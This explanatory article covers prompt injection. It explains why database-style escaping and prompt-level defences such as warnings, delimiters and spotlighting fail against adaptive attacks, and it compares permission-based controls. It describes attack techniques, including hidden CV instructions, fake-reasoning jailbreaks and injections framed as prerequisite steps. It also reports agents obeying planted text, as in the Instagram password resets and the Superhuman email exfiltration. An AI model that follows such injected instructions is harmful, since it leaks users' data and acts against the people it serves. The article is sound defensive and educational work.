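# Intuitive fixes for AI security and the published case against them

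## What prompt injection is and why database-style escaping does not stop it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The software gives the model a *prompt* containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails, web pages or documents the task requires. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from the developer or the user. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. It has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023, according to *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the attack's many forms.

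The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the software can do. In a translation app, an injection produces a silly sentence. It is more dangerous in an *agent*, a language model that can act through tools. A *tool* is any function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it, such as sending an email, running code or opening a web page. An injection can make an agent send the user's private email to a stranger.

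People new to prompt injection tend to propose the same few remedies: telling the model to ignore malicious text, giving it only its user's permissions, filtering what goes in and out, having a second model or a person check its work, or waiting for better models. Each has sensible arguments for it and a published case against it. The proposal with the longest history is to escape untrusted input, as database programmers learned to do decades ago.

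### Hidden text in a CV

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The developer writes an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements of the post. For each applicant, the software extracts the text of the PDF and joins it to that instruction, and the model receives both as one continuous text. An applicant could add a line in white letters on the white page, asking the model to approve them. A recruiter who opens the file won't see the line, but the extraction software ignores colour, so the line enters the prompt with the rest of the CV. If the model acts on it, the applicant has written part of the employer's instructions.

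*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending résumé-screening systems, identifies the vulnerability as candidate text reaching the instruction channel. It treats white ink, like every other way of hiding the text, as a means of delivery.

Applicants do this in practice, though they seldom write explicit instructions to the model. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 196,682 CVs held by the recruiting-software company hireEZ. It flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, and manual checks suggested that about 86% of the flags were correct. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, but no instructions. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening by language model was common. On these figures, roughly one CV in 1,400 contained an explicit instruction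 to the model. Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as prompt injection too, but a model misled by a false list of skills is not treating that list as an instruction.

The line between an order and a statement is not always firm. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten synthetic, equally qualified applicants for an IT support job a hundred times, with one sentence added to a single CV. A sentence ordering the model to place the candidate above all others raised that CV by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. A sentence that only praised the candidate raised it by 4.2 and 0.6 places, respectively. The advantage faded as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it had nearly vanished once about 80% did. Neither model is near the frontier of late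 2026, and the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other models or jobs. The praise matters for the question of escaping because it has none of the grammar of a command, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to it as strongly as to a command.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party plants the text in an email, web page, file or tool result that the model later processes, as with the CV. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect injection as a threat to real products. Damianakis and Psounis formalize the distinction by defining the model's input as a context *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the developer's system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is the data. The model is supposed to follow *s* and *u* and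 treat *d* as material to work on. Direct injection puts the attacker's text in *u*, and indirect injection puts it in *d*.

A *jailbreak* is an attack in which the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules, such as by giving instructions for making a drug. Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks are a kind of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the independent developer who named prompt injection, argues in a 2024 post included in Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*, that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had regarded jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection until an online discussion changed his mind. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a public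 catalogue of attacks on AI systems, still class jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection.

Damianakis and Psounis treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other. Getting a translation tool to write computer code breaks only the application's rules, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. Asking a model with no system prompt for forbidden content is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no developer instructions to override.

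A developer who thinks prompt injection is the same as jailbreaking may conclude that it only embarrasses the model's maker and is not the developer's problem. Willison describes this mistake in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), named after his term for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He also warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but allow a polite request to forward the sales figures to an outside address. The second request contains no forbidden wording and is harmful only because an attacker wrote it.

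### How the attack got its name

The AI safety company Preamble found the weakness first and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It made the report public that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits the report to Jon Cefalu.

The public learned of prompt injection from Riley Goodside, who posted examples on Twitter on 11 September 2022. He had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to print a joke instead of translating, and GPT-3 printed the joke. It did so even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection,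 the best-known attack on databases.

Within the week, Twitter users had used the technique on a bot that promoted remote work for the job site Remoteli.io. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes hundreds of people making the bot repeat embarrassing phrases until it shut down. By 16 September, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) had explained the discovery to hobbyist engineers using the same database comparison. The comparison is therefore as old as the name, and it suggested a remedy.

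### What escaping does for a database

A database takes commands in SQL, a language with a fixed grammar. A careless program builds each command by inserting the name a visitor typed between single quotation marks in a query. If the name is O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database tries to parse the rest of the name as SQL and returns an error. If an attacker types a command after the apostrophe, the database runs it.

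Escaping fixes this by marking the apostrophe as an ordinary character. A *parameterised query* is a tidier solution. The program writes the query with a placeholder where the name belongs and passes the name separately. The database usually works out the structure of the command from the query alone, then inserts the name, which it uses only as a value to compare with other values. No name can change the command's structure. Because this protection does not depend on recognising attacks, it also stops attacks that nobody has seen before.

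SQL injection has a simple, complete fix, and engineers understandably want the same for prompt injection. In both attacks, a program joins trusted and untrusted strings, and data ends up acting as an instruction. In the post that named prompt injection, Willison himself wished for a GPT-3 interface with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data.

### Why the fix does not carry over

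One OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, but it still followed text injected into the input. Goodside soon suggested putting the untrusted passage in quotation marks and escaping it, as in the JSON data format. Brian Mastenbrook then wrote an input that got past the quoting. His attempt was an *adaptive test*, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Much of the later argument depends on the difference between this and a *static test*, which runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive tests have since broken many defences that passed static ones. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his original post calling parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current model architectures.

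Within days of prompt injection being named, the programmer known as Glyph explained why escaping does not stop it, in a comment quoted by Willison (2022) in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*. Escaping works against SQL injection because it corrects an error of syntax, but a prompt has no formal syntax. The apostrophe in O'Brien is dangerous because SQL's grammar gives it a special role, and a programmer can list every character with such a role. In a prompt, any sentence in any human language might steer the model, so there is no list of characters to escape.

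Software splits a language model's prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. The model receives these numbers as one long sequence, computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the sequence and repeats the computation. A database parses commands and compares values with separate machinery, but a language model must put the developer's instruction and the applicant's CV through the same computation, because the CV is supposed to influence the answer.

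Developers of modern chat models surround each part of the prompt with role tags, special tokens that label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the models to give the labels different weight. If an application lets an outsider's text produce these tokens, the outsider can forge a label. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), called that flaw equivalent to SQL injection, and programmers can fix it in the same way, with ordinary escaping that makes the software treat such strings as plain text.

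Even when an attacker cannot forge role tags, the tags do not control how a model treats the text inside them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models represent these roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the measure for "reasoning". They scored 83% without any tags, and 85% again when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The scores depended on the style of the writing, which an attacker can freely imitate, and hardly at all on the tags. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other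 models.

*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so that the same word enters the model in one form when it belongs to an instruction and in another when it belongs to a document. Models built this way scored better on a test of separating the two, even without special safety training. This is the nearest thing to a parameterised prompt, but it does not guarantee separation. The rotation makes the difference easier for a model to learn, whereas a database running a parameterised query always keeps instructions and data apart. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stronger separation among the open research problems, and describes delimiters, role labels and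 written warnings as useful practices that create no hard security boundary.

Escaping is still useful for a model's output. An application that puts a model's answer into a web page has to neutralise any code in that answer first, as a Google paper discussed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* advises, and a program that passes the answer to a database still needs a parameterised query. These measures work because web browsers and databases have grammars. They protect the systems downstream but leave the model as open to injection as before.

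### The British warning

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published the fullest official statement against the analogy with SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, who publishes without a surname, released *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. He writes that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it is conceptually similar to SQL injection. He is well placed to judge, but this is his impression from conversations with colleagues, not a survey finding. He calls the comparison dangerous. People who expect a cure like the parameterised query will look for a product that supplies one and design the rest of the system as though they had it.

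His technical argument is that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to put instructions first and marking the data are all attempts to add one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The "may" is justified, because a model that predicts the next token can still learn to treat marked text differently, and training does teach this to a degree. But for models as they are now built, his argument rules out a guarantee that the distinction will hold against wording nobody has tried yet.

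David C proposes viewing prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem instead of as code injection. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into using that authority on the party's behalf.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that translates source code into a runnable form, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output.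 The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Every line of the compiler's code was correct when it was written. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having both the user's authority and its own, with no way to keep them apart. Of the obvious repairs he considers, forbidding output to SYSX would block legitimate uses, and forbidding that one file name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators, and each new clause either created a security hole or broke a program that had worked. Tymshare then let programs declare which of their two authorities they were using, but soon had applications that needed more than two.

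Hardy's answer was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

An email agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its user's authority to search and send mail, and it processes messages from strangers who lack that authority. If a stranger's message gets the model to forward a document, the mail system receives a permitted request from a permitted program. Hardy's fix worked because the compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, and its programmers knew which authority each was meant to use. The same fix can't be applied inside a language model, because no part of the model's computation handles only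 the user's text or only the stranger's. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can make the model request anything its tools allow, and to limit those requests with *deterministic controls*, rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model regardless of how a prompt is worded. He favours a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. Marking data as data is worth doing because it makes attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is unreliable, since an attacker can always rephrase, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He wants organisations to log what the model does and investigate failed tool calls, which may be signs of an attacker still refining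 an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

David C still accepts the historical part of the comparison with SQL injection. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, websites adopted databases faster than they adopted the defences, and attacks peaked around 2010. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that suffered breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications. Websites in 2010 could have installed a complete fix for SQL injection, but prompt injection has none.

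## Telling the model to ignore injected instructions

Language models follow written instructions, so the natural first response to prompt injection is to add an instruction to ignore injected commands. For example, the developer of a CV screener can add a line saying that applicants may try to influence their scores and that the model should ignore any commands in a CV. This takes a minute and needs no new software. Developers have built several defences on the same idea. All of them change the text of the prompt, but they differ in where they add wording and whether they also alter the untrusted text.

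### Warnings, delimiters, sandwiches and priority labels

The developer warns the model that the material may contain malicious instructions and tells it not to obey them. The reasoning is that a model that can summarise a contract can presumably also apply a rule about which text to obey. Some developers add examples that pair a document containing a planted command with the answer the model should give.

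Delimiters are marks around the untrusted text, such as rows of symbols or XML tags (bracketed labels that show where part of a document begins and ends). The developer tells the model to treat everything between the marks as material to work on. Without them, the model has to infer where the developer's words stop and the CV starts.

The sandwich defence repeats the task after the untrusted text, so that the legitimate request is the last thing the model processes before it answers. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) credits Alex Volkov with the idea. Developers now apply it to agents as well. In the version described in *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, the software adds a reminder of the original task after every tool result and labels it as coming from the user.

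Priority labels are prompt text that ranks the sources of a model's instructions. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a version that labels the system prompt "Priority 0" and immutable, and the user's message "Priority 2". AI companies also train models to rank their sources of instructions, but a label in the prompt only describes a ranking and does not change the model.

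### Spotlighting

Microsoft's *spotlighting* is the most developed of these defences. Delimiters mark only the start and end of a document, so a command planted in a long one may be thousands of words from the nearest mark. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) wanted a signal throughout the text that showed where it came from.

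They describe three versions. The first, delimiting, is the ordinary practice. The second, datamarking, replaces every space in the document with an unusual character. The third, encoding, converts the document into a scheme such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols with no visible words. Capable models can read Base64 without a separate decoding program. In each version, the system prompt explains what the software has done to the document and tells the model never to obey instructions inside it.

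Hines and colleagues tested the three versions on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack, an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a model that summarised the document and mentioned the odd instruction counted as having resisted.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning barely changed that rate. Delimiters cut it by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was answering questions about a document, 8% of attacks succeeded against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding.

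In the paper's headline result, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2% with minimal harm to the model's work. But for GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding brought the rate below 2%, and it made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding for the most capable models and datamarking for the others, since datamarking did no measurable harm on four standard benchmarks.

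They also considered attackers who know about the defence. They advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can include them in the planted text. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. If a marker consists of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of thirty. Even if the attacker can't guess the marker, the model may still obey a command inside correctly marked text.

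### The case for defending in the prompt

Any developer can use these defences with any model, including closed ones, without training or a second model. David C of the NCSC, who is otherwise sceptical of cures for prompt injection, cites the Microsoft work as evidence that marking data can make injection harder, and adds that even XML tags can help.

Google DeepMind found a warning that worked better than spotlighting. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) planted text in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 leak the user's passport number. They refined the attacks against an undefended model before adding defences. Spotlighting helped only marginally, as did describing prompt injection, with examples, before the untrusted text. A warning not to expose private information, placed after the untrusted text, worked much better.

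Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two written defences mainly to position, which is also the idea behind the sandwich. But the successful warning also prohibited what the attack was trying to do, so position may not explain the whole difference. A blanket ban on sharing private information is hard to use in a real product, because people sometimes want an assistant to send their passport number to an airline.

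Recent tests also give the sandwich some support. In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried it on four small open models. On one of their four sets of attacks, it at least halved how often each model followed the injected instruction. With Llama 3 8B, for example, the rate fell from 16.4% to 5.5%.

Developers have good reason to add two sentences to a prompt if doing so can halve the success rate of common attacks. Critics accept that such instructions sometimes help, but since 2023 they have objected to treating them as a security boundary.

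### The delimiter course and HackAPrompt

In spring 2023 the education company DeepLearning.AI released a free course on writing prompts, made with OpenAI and presented by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng. The course taught that delimiters help to avoid prompt injection. In its example, the text to be summarised contained an instruction to write a poem about pandas, and the model summarised the instruction instead of obeying it.

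Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, repeated the example and got the same reassuring result. He then got the model to write the panda poem in two ways. His first input included the delimiter itself, which he conceded a developer could block by stripping out delimiters or generating random ones. His second input contained no delimiters. It presented the summary as already delivered and followed it with a new request, and the model wrote the poem.

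Willison said the attacks worked because delimiters are only a few more tokens in the sequence the model receives. Two successes against one 2023 model show that an attacker can leave the delimiters untouched and still get the model to follow the text between them. Random markers would not prevent this. Two successes against one model cannot show how often such attacks work.

In HackAPrompt, an online contest held that May and June, more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to try to beat the defences on GPT-3, ChatGPT and the open model FlanT5-XXL. Each of the ten challenges gave the model a task, such as translating a sentence, and entrants had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead.

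Several challenges used prompt-level defences. One warned the model that evil people might try to mislead it, and another used a sandwich defence, which places the input between two sets of instructions. A third put the input inside tags, neutralised any tags that entrants typed, explained prompt injection to the model and told it to watch for it. A fourth inserted a backslash before every character of the input, much as datamarking would later put marks between words. The backslashes made English hard for the model to read, but entrants got past this defence by writing in Chinese, which packs more meaning into each character. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

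Sander Schulhoff, who ran the contest, and his colleagues concluded that prompt-based defences "*do not* work". He later went further in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, calling them "the worst of the worst defenses" and complaining that some companies offer them as solutions because recent research has wrongly found them effective.

HackAPrompt established that people who can keep trying will get past a warning, a sandwich or escaped tags, which is a narrower conclusion than "do not work". The contest had no undefended versions of the same challenges, so it can't show how much each defence lowered the success rate. Only 7.7% of the prompts that people tried in its practice area succeeded. Entrants could also see the prompt they were attacking and try again at once, but someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually can't do either.

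### Attacks that adapt

Spotlighting appeared after the contest, and its good results came from tests against a fixed list of simple attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Schulhoff co-wrote, reports that attacks adapted to each defence raised the success rate against both spotlighting and the sandwich defence from as low as 1% in a static test to above 95%.

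One injection that got past the sandwich defence presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such an attack, because the injected text doesn't conflict with that request. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without these defences.

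Deep and colleagues tested other defences of this kind by putting secrets in a system prompt and having an automated attacker rewrite its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Warnings, delimiters, priority labels and the sandwich defence all eventually failed, although the last two took longest to break.

### Why tags do not bind

Such results show that prompt-level defences fail, but not why. Ye and colleagues offer a mechanism based on their gardening experiment, in which a model's internal measure of who is speaking followed the style of the text and hardly responded to the role tags. They also tested whether attackers can exploit this.

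For the test, Ye and colleagues needed an attack that would work only if the model got the source of a text wrong. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and are trained to act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model write fake reasoning that concluded a harmful request was permissible, then put it in the user's message along with the request. A model that kept track of sources would treat this reasoning as a bad argument from someone else.

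The test covered six OpenAI models and used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with one message per request and no retries. A judge model counted an attack as successful if the answer supplied what was requested. Success rates were between 0 and 4% without the fake reasoning, even with standard jailbreaks. Adding the fake reasoning raised them to more than 80% on three of the models and to between 17 and 52% on the three versions of GPT-5.

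The fake reasoning might have worked because its arguments were persuasive, so Ye and colleagues tested the arguments and the style separately. They first replaced the arguments with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd arguments worked about as well as the plausible ones, with attack success rates of 60% and 63%. The researchers then kept the original arguments but had a model rewrite them in ordinary prose, without the clipped phrasing typical of a model's reasoning. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

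The internal measurements moved in the same direction. On the measure for "this is my own reasoning", the fake reasoning scored 79% before the rewrite and 29% after it, while the model's real reasoning scored 68%. In gpt-oss-20b, normalising the sentence structure alone cut attack success from 61% to 26%, and replacing one two-word phrase cut it to 42%.

These attacks were jailbreaks. For indirect injection, the user role matters most because agents follow users' instructions. Ye and colleagues put text written in the style of user messages inside tool-result tags. In four open models, the probability that it was user text, according to the internal measure, was still 76 to 88%.

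They then planted a command in web pages, telling an agent to send a file of secrets to an outside server, and varied the words around it in 212 ways. Some versions stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the measure for user text and 70% when it scored highest.

Warnings did not reliably help. In one transcript from Ye and colleagues, the user tells the agent to be careful not to run malicious commands hidden in the page. The agent first notes in its reasoning that uploading secrets is not allowed, but then adopts the planted reasoning and uploads the file.

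If this account is right, delimiters are at a disadvantage. Models see role tags throughout their training for conversation, yet style still influences them more than those tags do. They have had no such training on a developer's own XML tags. The account would also explain why datamarking and encoding did better than delimiters in Microsoft's tests, since both change how the untrusted text looks throughout and so disrupt its style. Hines and colleagues guessed at something similar but said they did not know why spotlighting works.

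The internal measurements come from only four open models of up to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep better track of sources. Rewriting the fake reasoning may also have changed more than its style, but a weaker argument is unlikely to have caused the fall, since the absurd arguments succeeded. Ye and colleagues expect companies to train models to recognise this trick, but argue that such training teaches a model to spot one more pattern without teaching it where text came from.

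### What marking data is still good for

Some injections involve no attacker. Hines and colleagues point out that ordinary documents are full of instructions meant for human readers, which a model may follow by mistake. For example, an email might ask a colleague to forward an attachment. Nobody adapts the wording of that email to get past a defence, so the good results of static tests are a more reliable guide to accidental injections than to deliberate attacks.

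Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to an old fix for telephone networks. Early networks carried voices and control signals on the same line, and the two sometimes interfered. Engineers moved the control signals to high tones that speech would not produce by accident. This stopped the interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Only a separate channel for control signals solved the problem, and the researchers see no straightforward way to build one into current language models.

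Marking also makes crude attacks harder, such as a stock injection that someone pastes into thousands of web pages without knowing what will read them. Combining defences helps further. When Deep and colleagues added an input filter to their prompt-level defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the system prompt, and none extracted a secret. Willison (2026) still warns against relying on such results where an injection could do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 attempts failed against an email agent with anti-injection rules in its prompt.

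A warning that is too blunt for a finished product can still help to train a better model. Shi and colleagues collected injections that had succeeded against Gemini, ran them again with the warning in place, and kept the answers in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini on those answers.

Training can also make delimiters more effective. Zhao and colleagues added four new delimiters to a model's vocabulary, to mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. Each is a list of numbers that corresponds to no word. They adjusted only those numbers, using about 51,000 examples, some with injections added. The table shows how often each model followed the injected instruction under the most successful of three kinds of attack.

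| Model | No defence | Written reminder | Sandwich | Trained delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 34.6% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5% | 29.8% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 89.9% | 75.0% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.8% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 0% |

The handwritten defences also lowered the quality of the models' ordinary answers. A judge model preferred the undefended Llama 3 8B's answers to a reference model's in 34% of cases. The rate fell to 24% with the reminder and 27% with the sandwich, but was 36% with the trained delimiters.

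The position of the tokens also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained four such tokens on Llama 3.1 8B but put them all at the front of the prompt, 34% of the attacks in another test set succeeded, compared with 3% when the tokens were at the boundaries. A model can therefore learn to use a marked boundary, at least against familiar attacks.

Zhao and colleagues report that their delimiters also withstand adaptive attacks, but they tested only five fixed ways of forging the delimiters, all of which had appeared in the training examples. An attacker who followed Ye and colleagues' findings would write the injection in the style of a user instead of forging delimiters.

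## Giving the agent the same permissions as its user

Unlike prompt-level defences, which try to influence the model's decisions, another common proposal limits what the model can access. An agent working for a customer gets that customer's permissions, so it can't open anyone else's records even if it obeys every malicious instruction.

The software developer Ayende gives the clearest public defence of this idea in *AI Agents Security*, a blog post on the "on-behalf-of" concept. Ayende advises companies to treat an agent they have built as an outsider with the same access as the user it represents, rather than as part of their own system, as they tend to do. Ayende compares this to how a prison lets a defence lawyer in to meet an inmate and cooperates within limits, without assuming that the lawyer is on its side.

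In Ayende's example, an online shop's agent can read the customer's own invoices and the product catalogue, both of which the customer can already see. It gets them in a more convenient form, such as every invoice between two dates. It can find out whether a product is in stock but not how many the shop has left. To change anything, it has to send a request through the shop's ordinary programming interface, which applies the usual business rules and keeps a record. The agent can still look through past orders and put something suitable in the cart.

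Suppose the customer then persuades the agent to look up a neighbour's orders. Ayende wants this request to be refused, just as a properly built shop refuses a customer who changes the customer number in a web address. The database checks the customer's rights and returns nothing, even if the model is completely fooled. Nobody has to recognise the attack, and the shop doesn't need a smarter model or a second model to watch the first, either of which would cost more. Ayende concludes that the agent cannot do any damage its user could not do alone.

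### When the user is the attacker

The argument holds against a dishonest user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this kind of confused deputy attack using a set *R* of permissions, each pairing a user or agent with a resource they may use. The attack is possible when (user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent has access because it also does administrative work. If the agent has exactly the user's permissions, the two conditions can't both be true.

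The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to show why access checks belong outside the model. Its tool returned the medical history for any patient number the model supplied. A test patient, John Doe, asked for another patient's history and got it. The researchers then added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to access only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed, but John Doe got the other patient's record again by submitting a supposed diabetes study with an instruction hidden in the file.

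Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested patient number with the logged-in user's and refuse if they differed. A shorter fix takes the number from the login session, so the model never supplies one. With the comparison in place, the hidden instruction failed even under the original, weaker prompt. The test used Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, and newer models might resist the hidden instruction without the check. The check works equally well with older and newer models because it only compares two numbers.

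A missing check of this kind let attackers take over thousands of Instagram accounts in spring 2026. Meta had announced in March that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers asked the assistant to link someone else's account to their own email address, and it sent that address what they needed to reset the password. The takeovers began around 17 April, according to the official notice described in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) names the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force among the victims. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication.

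Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were potentially affected. SecurityWeek notes that the true number may be smaller, because some who reset a password may have been the rightful owners. According to internal documents cited in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), about 34,000 accounts were affected, and attackers breached 20,000 of them.

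Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the support tool worked as intended and attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which did not check that the email address supplied was the one on the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, instead compared the bot to human support staff whom a caller can trick. The two explanations are compatible. The assistant could trigger a password reset for an account the requester did not control, and no software outside the model blocked the request.

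Account recovery is a hard case for the on-behalf-of rule because someone who is locked out can't log in, so the agent has no user's permissions to copy. The safe starting point is to let the agent do only what an anonymous visitor can, which is request a reset link sent to the address already on file. Companies have a reason to give agents more permissions. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had contributed to a 30% one-year increase in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

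Some agent software has no per-user permissions. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools, and found none that checked tool calls against the individual user's permissions. The developers of OpenClaw, the best known of the four, say they left this out by design. They assume a personal assistant with one trusted operator, so there is no less privileged user to guard against. This assumption fails once several people can message the agent.

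### When a stranger writes the text

Readers of Ayende's post raised a different problem in the comments. One of them, Jason, pointed out that a shop's agent also reads text by other people, such as customer reviews and sellers' product descriptions. If a customer asks for drills with no complaints about overheating, the agent has to read the reviews, and one of them could contain an injection. If the customer then manages their account in the same session, the injection can influence what the agent does there. The permission check won't block the resulting changes, because customers are allowed to change their own carts and accounts.

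An identity check shows whose authority the agent is using, but not whether that person wanted the action. Nik Kale, an engineer who works on standards for agent identity, argues this in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. In his example, a user asks for a summary of a PDF, and hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. All the credentials are valid, but the user asked for neither action.

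Siu and colleagues designed some of their tests around the same distinction. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to read a memo and complete its action items, one of which is to email out a client's contact list. The agent should comply in the version where a verified colleague wrote the memo, and refuse in the version where the author is an outsider whose identity the software could not verify. The user, the memo's text and the requested action are identical in both, so checking the user's permissions would produce the same result each time and be wrong in one case.

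The email app Superhuman had this weakness in late 2025. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the security firm's researchers sent a message containing an injection to a test inbox. The user never opened the message, but when they asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, the assistant read it and produced a reply that made the user's browser send private emails to a form the researchers controlled. The researchers got the full text of several sensitive emails from one response, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test.

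*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) traces an email leak to a rule that let the Superhuman app load images from a Google domain that also hosts forms. The app's AI assistant read only mail that its user was entitled to read, so matching its permissions to the user's would not have prevented the leak. Superhuman could block leaks through that domain without making the model any better at telling whose instructions it was following.

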